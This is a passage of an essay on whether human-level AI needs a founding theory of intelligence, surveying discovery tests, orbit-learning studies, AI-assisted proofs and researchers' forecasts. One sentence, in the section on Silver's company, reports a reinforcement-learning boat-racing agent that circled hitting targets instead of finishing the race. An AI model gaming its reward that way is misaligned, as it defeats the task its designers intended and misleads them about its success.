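| The AI has to match | Must it be able to found a science? |
|---|---|
| A typical adult | No |
| A competent professional in every occupation | No, though it must do the ordinary research that most scientists do |
| The best person in every field | Yes |
| All of humanity, over centuries | Yes, repeatedly and in many fields |

The definition of human-level AI refers to the work "people can do", which may mean people in general or anyone who ever lived. On the second, stricter reading, human-level AI would have to be capable of discoveries like Newton's. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, takes this reading and has proposed the rediscovery of general relativity as a test. Superhuman AI has to meet the stricter standard in any case. Deutsch would reject the distinction. He thinks the ability to explain is all or nothing, so an AI that could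 never found a science, however long it worked, would lack something every person has.

Even by the stricter standard, an AI's failure would not show that its builders need a founding theory. They might need only a new method, such as a better way to reward original ideas. Success would be more informative. If ordinary engineering produced an AI that could found sciences, that AI might also find any missing theory of intelligence, and nobody would have to wait for a human genius to find it.

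The fact that AI systems haven't made such a discovery is very weak evidence about what they can do, because people rarely make them either. Ricón's list has six, including Darwin's, and the earliest is heliocentrism, which Copernicus published in 1543. That is about one every 80 years, with all the world's scientists at work. At that rate, even if AI systems had been as productive as the whole of human science for the past year, they would have had only a little over a 1% chance of making one.

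### Anderson, Abrahams and Fei-Fei Li

In 2009 the journal *Science* published two papers on automated research. One described Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about the genes of yeast. The other described a Cornell University program that, according to BBC Science Focus, worked out laws including Newton's second law of motion from data on a swinging pendulum.

The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson and his fellow physicist Elihu Abrahams replied in a letter titled *Machines Fall Short of Revolutionary Science*. They relied on Kuhn's distinction between normal science, done within a paradigm, and revolutions. They wrote that machines might contribute to normal science, but they saw no mechanism for a machine to create a Kuhnian revolution and so establish a new physical law.

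This argument was fair to the Cornell program. Its designers chose the pendulum, decided what to measure and supplied the mathematical operations to search through, whereas Newton had to work out for himself what mass and force were. The argument is much weaker when applied to all machines, because nobody can explain how people make such discoveries either. Kuhn explained when revolutions tend to happen but said little about how anyone thinks of the new paradigm.

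Ross King, who led the work on Adam, is now an organizer of the Nobel Turing Challenge, which asks for an AI that makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2050 without human intervention. In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, King calls it "almost certain" that AI will become good enough and wonders only whether it will take 10 years or 50. The same article, from October 2025, reports a study of 57 AI agents. They completed separate research tasks about 70% of the time, but only about 1% of the time could they take a project from the initial idea to a full report. That looks like a failure of originality, but unreliability could produce it too. A chain of 13 steps, each with a 70% chance of success, has a

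$$0.7^{13} \approx 1\%$$

chance of succeeding as a whole, and agents have become a good deal more reliable since then.

In a 2025 podcast interview, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that today's AI could not come up with the equations Newton wrote in the 17th century, even if people gave it all the data that modern instruments have collected on the motion of celestial bodies. Li's ImageNet collection of labeled pictures helped start the deep learning boom.

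Nobody can test this fairly with an ordinary LLM, because its training data includes Newton's laws many times over. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, mention a specialized network from 2023 that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. Their own experiment comes closer to Li's challenge, since they trained a model on orbits without building in any physics.

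### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues, who include the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next ones. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. Kepler could predict planets well too, but he didn't know why they moved as they did. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had got as far as Newton's law, which gives the force $F$ between a planet and its sun from their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

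$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They first trained the model a little further, on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and asked it for the rest. Its answers were poor. Then they trained it on thousands more systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find out what law its answers followed. They repeated the search on five samples, which they called galaxies, each drawn from many solar systems. Every galaxy yielded a different law and all five were wrong. For one of them it was

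$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

in which distance plays no part.

An orbit contains no information about a planet's mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the model two true force values from each test system, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also showed that the task was possible by testing a very simple method, which recovered Newton's law in all five galaxies when given the true masses, positions and velocities.

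In a smaller trial, the researchers gave three LLMs (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without telling them that the numbers were forces. The models' predictions of the other 440 forces were mostly poor. They had learned Newton's law but didn't identify that it applied. All three models are now well over a year old.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the transformer. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary labels, so it had to learn which labels stood for neighboring places, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, a model can't find a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that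 it would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

This model predicted orbits well, but it still worked like Kepler, by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions. Liu and colleagues then let it see only the last two. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

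where $\vec r_t$ is its present position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the model had to calculate the pull. When the researchers examined its internal activity, they could read off the force almost exactly.

A transformer can therefore arrive at something like Newtonian force from orbits alone. But the researchers who limited it to two positions already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They also knew to look for a force inside the network, which never produced an equation. The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not favor Newton's approach. Newton had reason to prefer his law because it also explained falling bodies, the Moon and the tides, whereas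 a model trained only on planets has no such range of phenomena to unify. A fairer version of Li's challenge would include all those phenomena and reward the model for explaining them with as few principles as possible.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see the same preference for prediction across physics. Early AI contributions, like the Cornell program, searched for equations. The prominent recent ones, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately but supply no clear theory. If this continues, they warn, AI may struggle to ever propose a serious candidate theory of quantum gravity.

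### Wolf's good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes the sceptical case in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* by comparing LLMs to himself as a student. He got top marks all through school, then went to MIT for his doctorate and was shocked to discover that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer any question in the book but had trouble inventing anything that wasn't in it. Wolf argues that LLMs have the same weakness. Their developers train and test them on questions with known answers, while a great scientist asks whether everyone might be wrong. His example is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth goes around the Sun "despite all his training dataset".

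The example is weaker than it looks because Copernicus knew that some ancient Greeks had thought the Earth moved. Wolf also uses two very different standards. He writes that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year and usually win Nobel prizes, and he counts the use of CRISPR for gene editing as one. At that rate there would be 80 to 160 of them for every discovery on Ricón's list, which does not include CRISPR. Later in the essay, he says that an Einstein-level advance in Go would be to invent the game itself, and that in mathematics it would be to connect unrelated fields and so open a new area of research. He was still making the Go comparison that June, according to Fortune (2025).

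He was already sure that AI would soon produce a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians could, and he did not think this would count. That makes his position harder to refute by solving famous problems, and he deserves credit for saying so in advance. He also wrote that LLMs had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, which is no longer true. Claude Fable 5's match between gravitational-wave memory and weak lensing is a small example, though a person suggested how to look for it.

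Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a more specific diagnosis from a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind. AI agents that work on open research problems improve quickly at first by varying and combining known methods, then level off while human experts keep improving. Raileanu attributes this to the reward. Reinforcement learning can find very surprising solutions, such as a famous AlphaGo move that no human would have played, but only when a program can score the result. Nobody knows how to score a promising dead end. The vacuum tube, which early computers needed, came from efforts to amplify radio signals, so rewarding inventors only for better calculators would have missed it.

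She provisionally suggests letting an LLM judge which ideas a person would find interesting, and keeping those that might become useful when combined with something else. Nobody yet knows how well this will work for science. But if she is right about the cause, the missing piece is a new way to score ideas, which developers could test and improve without a theory of creativity.

### The 1911 test

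Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery that it could not have read about. Hassabis proposed the best-known version of this test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training an LLM only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This account comes from *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张 [Zhang], 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a *Nature* feature.

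The choice of year makes the test easier than it sounds. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and he had used that principle to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. The training data would therefore include the idea behind the falling man and the accelerating box, so the model would not have to make the leap that Zahavy thinks an LLM can't make. It would still have to come up with curved spacetime and find the equations, which took Einstein four more years. A cutoff of 1906 would better test whether an LLM can make the leap Zahavy describes.

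Several groups have trained models on old texts, but these models are all far smaller than the best current systems. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a Polish collection of texts from before 1918, gives the sizes of two others, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. The largest with published figures is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The last column below uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

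| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Pieces of text | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7 billion | 54 billion | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| GPT-3 (2020), for comparison | 2019 | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |

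Talkie took about a fifteenth as much computation as GPT-3, and the largest models of 2025 took thousands of times as much as talkie.

The most direct attempt at the test so far is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. According to Zhang, Hla hoped that it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Hla described to the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it couldn't develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics books without making sense as physics.

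An occasional good phrase among many bad ones is weak evidence of insight, because the person reading the answers knows which phrase to look for. The failures don't prove much either, because a modern model of this size can't do original physics even with all of modern physics in its training data. It would also lack the long reinforcement learning that taught larger models to reason.

### Keeping the future out

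Levine and colleagues proposed a similar test for talkie, using inventions and ideas from after 1930. One of them is Turing's 1936 paper on computation, a clear example of a founding theory. Turing drew on Gödel's theorem, which was published in 1931, so the model would lack an important clue. They had no results from such a test when they announced talkie in April 2026, but they did try a smaller one. They gave models that had never read about digital computers some example Python programs and asked for new ones. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with model size.

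Talkie also has some knowledge of events after its cutoff, including the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. Later text can get into training data when libraries record wrong dates or editors add modern introductions to old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) identifies a less obvious source in a model with an earlier cutoff. The filter for that model's data used each publication's main date, so later volumes of a journal that started before 1913 could get through. A single encyclopedia article from 1920 could invalidate a test on general relativity.

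Modern knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge its answers, and an early version learned to speak in bulleted lists, like a chatbot. Modern knowledge can enter through the questions too, as with Hla's elevator, because the person who writes them knows what the answer should be.

A stricter filter would leave even less text, and text is already scarce. Machine transcription of old print is so poor that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from it as from text transcribed by people, though simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Levine and colleagues think they can eventually collect well over a trillion tokens of text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. So with present methods, nobody can run the 1911 test on a system as capable as the ones that prove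 famous theorems. Einstein read a minute fraction of what is already in talkie's training data, so a model that learned as efficiently as he did would have enough text.

One way around this is to invent a world whose laws nobody has written about. BBC Science Focus describes an "AI physicist" built at MIT in 2018, which observed a ball bouncing in simulated worlds, found the laws of each and combined some of them into more general ones. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British government research funding agency ARIA, applies the idea to current AI systems. ARIA wants to find out whether these systems, given plenty of computing power, can infer new rules of nature or only produce variations on their training data. Such a test could use the strongest models available, because the laws would not be in their training data. It would still leave out part of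 what Newton did, because somebody has to design the universe and decide what there is to discover in it.

### New concepts or old ones combined

The best models have made real discoveries, mostly in mathematics. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan, whose orbit study is among the sceptics' best evidence, called this a genuine conceptual advance. Zhang reports him as saying that the AI introduced some new abstractions on a small scale rather than relying on brute force. In the same account, Mullainathan adds that the AI combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and that nothing in the result resembled Einstein's sudden break with what came before.

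The largest result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026. Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. That amounts to a statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

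$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for all but small values of $x$. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

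Alpöge's own account is the best evidence of who contributed what. He had prepared for years to attack the problem. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*, he says he guided the work to "the right situation" by analogy with a simpler case. From there Claude increasingly took over. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, an established technique for carrying a highly symmetric function over to a different group of symmetries. One of Claude's ideas was to set the chain's length to the square root of a quantity $X$ in the proof, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", Alpöge wrote, and he acknowledged that he had not mastered all the mathematics it used.

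On this account, a person chose the direction and the tools he names already existed, but Claude used them in a new way that went beyond what the person guiding it could have done. That is more than filling in details, but most great theorems come about this way, and few people would rank the proof of one with the *Principia*. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so the proof did not overturn a view. It may contain a concept that starts a new field, but nobody can tell yet. In International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard is "super excited" about the result but points out that no human fully understands the proof.

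Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another famous conjecture almost simultaneously. The conjecture dates from 1979 and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Merton would have called this a multiple discovery. The proofs are impressive, but their timing suggests that any sufficiently capable system could have reached the result from existing mathematics, without a lone leap.

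In September, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, had objected to this kind of race in a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The proxy worked well in the past because a person who solved a great problem nearly always understood the solution and could teach it to others. With a Lean file of 17 million lines, mathematicians can have a solution without understanding it.

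The systems in the Lean and orbit studies became very good at what a program could score, but the value of a founding theory lies in what it explains. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't measure how much the proof explains. Similarly, prediction error in the orbit study could not distinguish a law of gravity from a curve that fit well.

The gap may not last. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have already rewritten the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original, and that readable explanations are beginning to appear. If AI systems help write these explanations, they will also contribute to understanding.

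### A candidate for quantum gravity

Physics has no equivalent of Lean, so results there are harder to judge. In November, the physicist Nathaniel Craig and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made progress on defining part of the Standard Model on a lattice, a grid of separate points in space and time, which physicists had struggled to do for decades. The Standard Model is the accepted theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed proof. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

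A much bolder paper followed on November 25. In it, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, proposed a theory of quantum gravity that he had developed in long exchanges with Astra. The theory builds spacetime out of regions bounded by intersecting cones of light. According to VentureBeat, the paper derives Einstein's equations as an approximation at low energies and reproduces the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area.

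Other physicists dispute the paper. A theory of this kind must agree with the black hole formula, but that agreement doesn't distinguish the proposal from string theory and its main rival, loop quantum gravity, which have both produced versions of the formula. The proposal also covers only gravity in empty space. To rank with Newton's theory, it would have to include matter and predict something observers could check.

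This is at least the sort of theory that Shalyt and colleagues, writing in July, feared AI might never propose, although a physicist was involved throughout. If it succeeds, the credit will depend much more on whether the central idea came from Chandrasekaran or Astra than on who did the calculations. It would not pass the test that Deutsch accepted, because Astra did not choose the problem. Physicists had already been working on quantum gravity for decades.

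## How much new thinking researchers believe remains

The fourth premise is that supplying whatever AI still lacks would take a discovery on Newton's or Darwin's scale. Most researchers hold one of four positions on how much is missing. Some expect ordinary engineering to be enough. Others think engineers will need to add one or two new methods to today's LLMs. A third group would replace LLMs with systems that learn differently. That would be a bigger change, but still a new method unless it came with an explanation of what intelligence is. A few think AI lacks a founding theory.

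| Person | Date | View | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI is here or nearly here | Ordinary engineering |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Not here yet, but even odds on a minimal form by 2028 | Not stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% that one or two big ideas are missing | Engineering, or one or two new methods |
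| Sam Altman, OpenAI | March 2026 | Expects a design as much better as the transformer was | A new method, perhaps not a necessary one |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | 2025 and 2026 | LLMs need other kinds of component | One or two new methods |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Research matters again, not only scale | A new method he has not described |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | 2025 | Scaling LLMs will not be enough | A different approach to learning |
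| David Silver, Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | Machines should learn from experience alone | A different approach to learning |
| Rich Sutton, Oak Lab | 2026 | LLMs are about a quarter of intelligence | A different approach to learning |
| Herbert Roitblat | 2025 | Needs discoveries that are very hard to predict | Close to a founding theory |
| David Deutsch | 2012 | Needs a philosophical theory of how people create explanations | A founding theory |

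### From nothing missing to one or two ideas

Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. But Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier that year he had told an interviewer that he was 70 to 80% there, R&D World reported.

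If Brockman is right, the strongest version of the claim is already false, because nothing OpenAI has disclosed about Astra involves a theory of intelligence. Few researchers outside the company have agreed with him. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularize the term AGI, called such declarations premature two weeks later, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance that "minimal" AGI, which he defines as a system that can do the cognitive things people typically can, would arrive by 2028.

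In his forecast, Legg gives a date for AGI but doesn't specify what has to happen first. But someone who expects AGI that soon is unlikely to think it depends on a breakthrough comparable to Newton's, unless they also expect an AI to make it.

Hassabis thought existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that "there's still one or two big ideas left" at roughly 50%. He said this on a podcast, quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the online AI magazine Transformer. In April he listed what is still missing as continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

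Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October he expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain and thinks it should be able to do what Einstein did, so his standard is one of the strictest. Even so, he expects that at most a couple of big ideas are missing and that somebody will find them within a few years. Researchers at large companies have found new methods such as the transformer in about that time, but nobody has ever had good reason to predict a founding theory like Newton's or Darwin's three years ahead.

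In March 2026, when asked about research, Altman said he would bet that there is a new architecture, or network design, that is "going to be as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs, and that he would look for it with AI's help. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that AGI requires such a design. Altman predicted that a much better design exists, but he did not say in the quoted remark that AGI requires it.

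The size he had in mind is fairly clear, though. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer helped as much as a roughly 350-fold increase in computation, or some four years of growth in budgets. OpenAI has since hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs, so it is evidently looking for another advance of that kind.

Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, is more certain that something is missing. In a May 2025 *New York Times* article quoted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, he and other sceptics say that human-level AI needs at least one big idea that nobody has had yet. The article adds that the idea could come tomorrow, but the industry would then need years to develop it. The transformer could be an example of such a delay, since it reached the general public as ChatGPT five years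 after its invention.

### What the critics would build instead

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is probably the best-known critic of LLMs. Before leaving, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He proposes instead a world model, a system that learns how the world behaves and can predict the results of an action. It would learn from sights and sounds as well as words, and would predict abstract summaries, as V-JEPA 2 does with video. A second part of the system would act, observe the consequences and apply the lessons elsewhere. Before acting, the system could try several plans inside the model and choose the best, so it should need much less trial and error in the real world.

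LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to work on world models. Existing ones are crude. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the magazine Transformer that they were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them about where LLMs were in 2019. To improve, they need far more data, preferably first-person video of everyday tasks, and companies are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. LeCun's approach therefore requires a new method and then a great deal of scaling.

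It's also unclear how much of what he wants to add LLMs already have. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used this representation to choose its moves. But when other researchers trained transformers to give driving directions in New York City, the models predicted turns almost perfectly even though their internal map contained many impossible streets. The evidence doesn't show whether better training would correct such a map or whether the network needs a different design.

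Silver and Sutton object less to the design of LLMs than to what they learn from. Sutton supervised Silver's doctorate, and Silver led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning until 2026. In their view, machines should learn from their own experience, as animals do, and not from what people have written. One of the main ideas behind this approach is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total reward that will follow from each situation $s$. After each step it calculates

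$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If $\delta$ is positive, things went better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate for $s$ a little. Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, and a move later thinks it has 70%. With $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, $\delta$ is 0.2, so the program learns that the earlier position was better than it had thought, without waiting for the game to end.

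Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells behave in much the same way. They fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Few other ideas in AI explain anything about brains, so temporal-difference learning has a better claim than the transformer to be part of a founding theory of intelligence. If Silver and Sutton are right, the main problem is with the first premise, that the principle is unknown, rather than with the fourth. An important part of the principle would have been in print since the 1980s, and the remaining task would be to make it work on a large scale.

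Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over a billion dollars in April 2026 to try. Its approach is modeled on AlphaZero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat the leading chess program of the time. Chess has a clear winner, so good play is easy to reward. Judging which of a hospital manager's decisions deserves a reward is much harder, and a badly chosen reward can produce useless behavior. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more points than finishing the race.

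Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, concentrates on continual learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent can't finish learning about it before starting work and has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units to random values during training, so that some of the network is always ready to learn. In 2024, Sutton and his colleagues showed that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks and that continual backprop prevents this loss. That problem is related to forgetting but not quite the same, so his confidence goes somewhat beyond the published evidence. Still, he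 plainly thinks that a learning procedure is missing and that he is close to having it.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued in a 2025 lecture that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that LLMs imitate only one of them. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, gives a simple example of such a combination, in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes logical sense. Mathematicians already work this way. Lean, a symbolic program, checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge developed with Claude. In mathematics, the combination needed no new theory, but most subjects have no equivalent of Lean.

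Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, has the more ambitious aim of using symbols to help AI invent new concepts. He thinks people keep a mental graph of concepts that they can add to, while an LLM can only recombine what it has because its parameters are fixed after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, reports that its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet by imitating the scales of a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design, though they were not qualified to judge it. Scientists had also been publishing papers on structures inspired by butterfly wings for decades. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that Cao's system can invent a concept that an LLM can't.

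Sutton wrote to Marcus to salute him for being the first to argue "for the limitations of LLMs". Marcus presents this as a conversion, but Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" never claimed that LLMs were the answer. Their remedies are also nearly opposite. Marcus would build more structure into AI systems, while Sutton thinks researchers have already built in too much of their own knowledge. Both may be right that something is missing, but at most one can be right about what it is. Still, each would regard his own proposal as something to build and test in the next few years.

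Sutskever's position is less clear. He said in November 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", and that today's models generalize much worse than people. He also said he couldn't discuss his own ideas freely, so they could be anything from an addition to LLMs to a replacement.

### Closer to a founding theory

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat comes closer to the claim than any of these people. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he argues that AI systems succeed because people have already solved the hard part of each problem. He lists 17 things that people supply, including the training data, the network's design, the choice of problem and the prompt. In his account, the machine only adjusts its parameters.

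Roitblat thinks machines lack a way to solve insight problems, which become easy only when one looks at them differently. In his example, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 that are left. One could try millions of arrangements without finding out why none of them works. But opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. The dominoes can't cover these because each one covers a square of each color. Roitblat says that current models can repeat such solutions but can't find them for problems nobody has solved. He thinks general intelligence may be possible but will take inventions and discoveries that are "very difficult to predict".

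His list understates the machine's part, because nearly all of an LLM's abilities come from adjusting the parameters. People don't design their own brains or write their own schoolbooks either. His claim about insight now has a counterexample in AI's refutation of Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture, which Mullainathan called a genuine conceptual advance. But people chose the problem, so his point about who frames the questions still has some force.

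Roitblat doesn't say that the missing discoveries would form a single theory. Of the people in the table, only Deutsch clearly says so, and even he thinks one idea may be enough. Penrose would belong beside him, though Penrose's theory would be one of physics.

### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, as evidence that most experts think a great discovery is necessary. The survey appeared in March 2025 as part of a study by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. In the survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

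Journalists made this finding narrower or stronger when they reworded it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the answer to LLMs alone, although the question covered every current approach. The *New York Times* article that quoted Frosst dropped the word "scaling" and reported that more than three-quarters thought today's methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. But a researcher could easily believe that scaling will fail and that combining today's methods in a better way will succeed.

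The question did not cover how large the missing advance would be, so the result doesn't show that 76% expect a founding theory. Scaling is only one part of ordinary engineering, and someone who thinks AI mainly needs better data and tools could answer "unlikely". So could someone who is waiting for a single method of continual learning, for LeCun's world models, or for a breakthrough comparable to Newton's.

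Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents had existing methods in mind. When asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% said at least half. Of those who answered questions about embodied AI, the study of agents with physical bodies, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of the field. Symbolic AI and robotics are both more than half a century old. The panel members who wrote on embodied AI thought that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks for a human-level agent, and saw no obstacle in principle. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarizes the study's list of shortcomings, which includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning. These look more like separate problems, as in McCarthy's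 comparison with genetics, than a single missing principle.

The 76% may represent fewer people than it seems to, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, and AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* gives 36% for its own theme. If the share for AGI was in the same range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, not 361. People who chose a theme probably also have stronger views on it. The survey came before most of the progress of the past two years, including the reasoning models that now solve nearly all the ARC puzzles, so some respondents have probably changed their minds.

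### Khoja and Hiscott's missing abilities

A more informative approach is to list what AI still can't do and estimate how large an advance each item needs. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025) tries to do this. It defines AGI as a system that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, a definition Khoja had developed earlier with many co-authors. The definition covers ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

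Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" work is incremental, a "standard breakthrough" is about as big an advance as the first reasoning model, and a "paradigm shift" is as big an advance as the pretrained transformer.

| Missing ability | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 43.8% for GPT-4o and 70.8% for GPT-5 on a test where people average 88.9% | Business as usual |
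| Intuitive physics | Best models barely above chance at spotting impossible videos | Business as usual |
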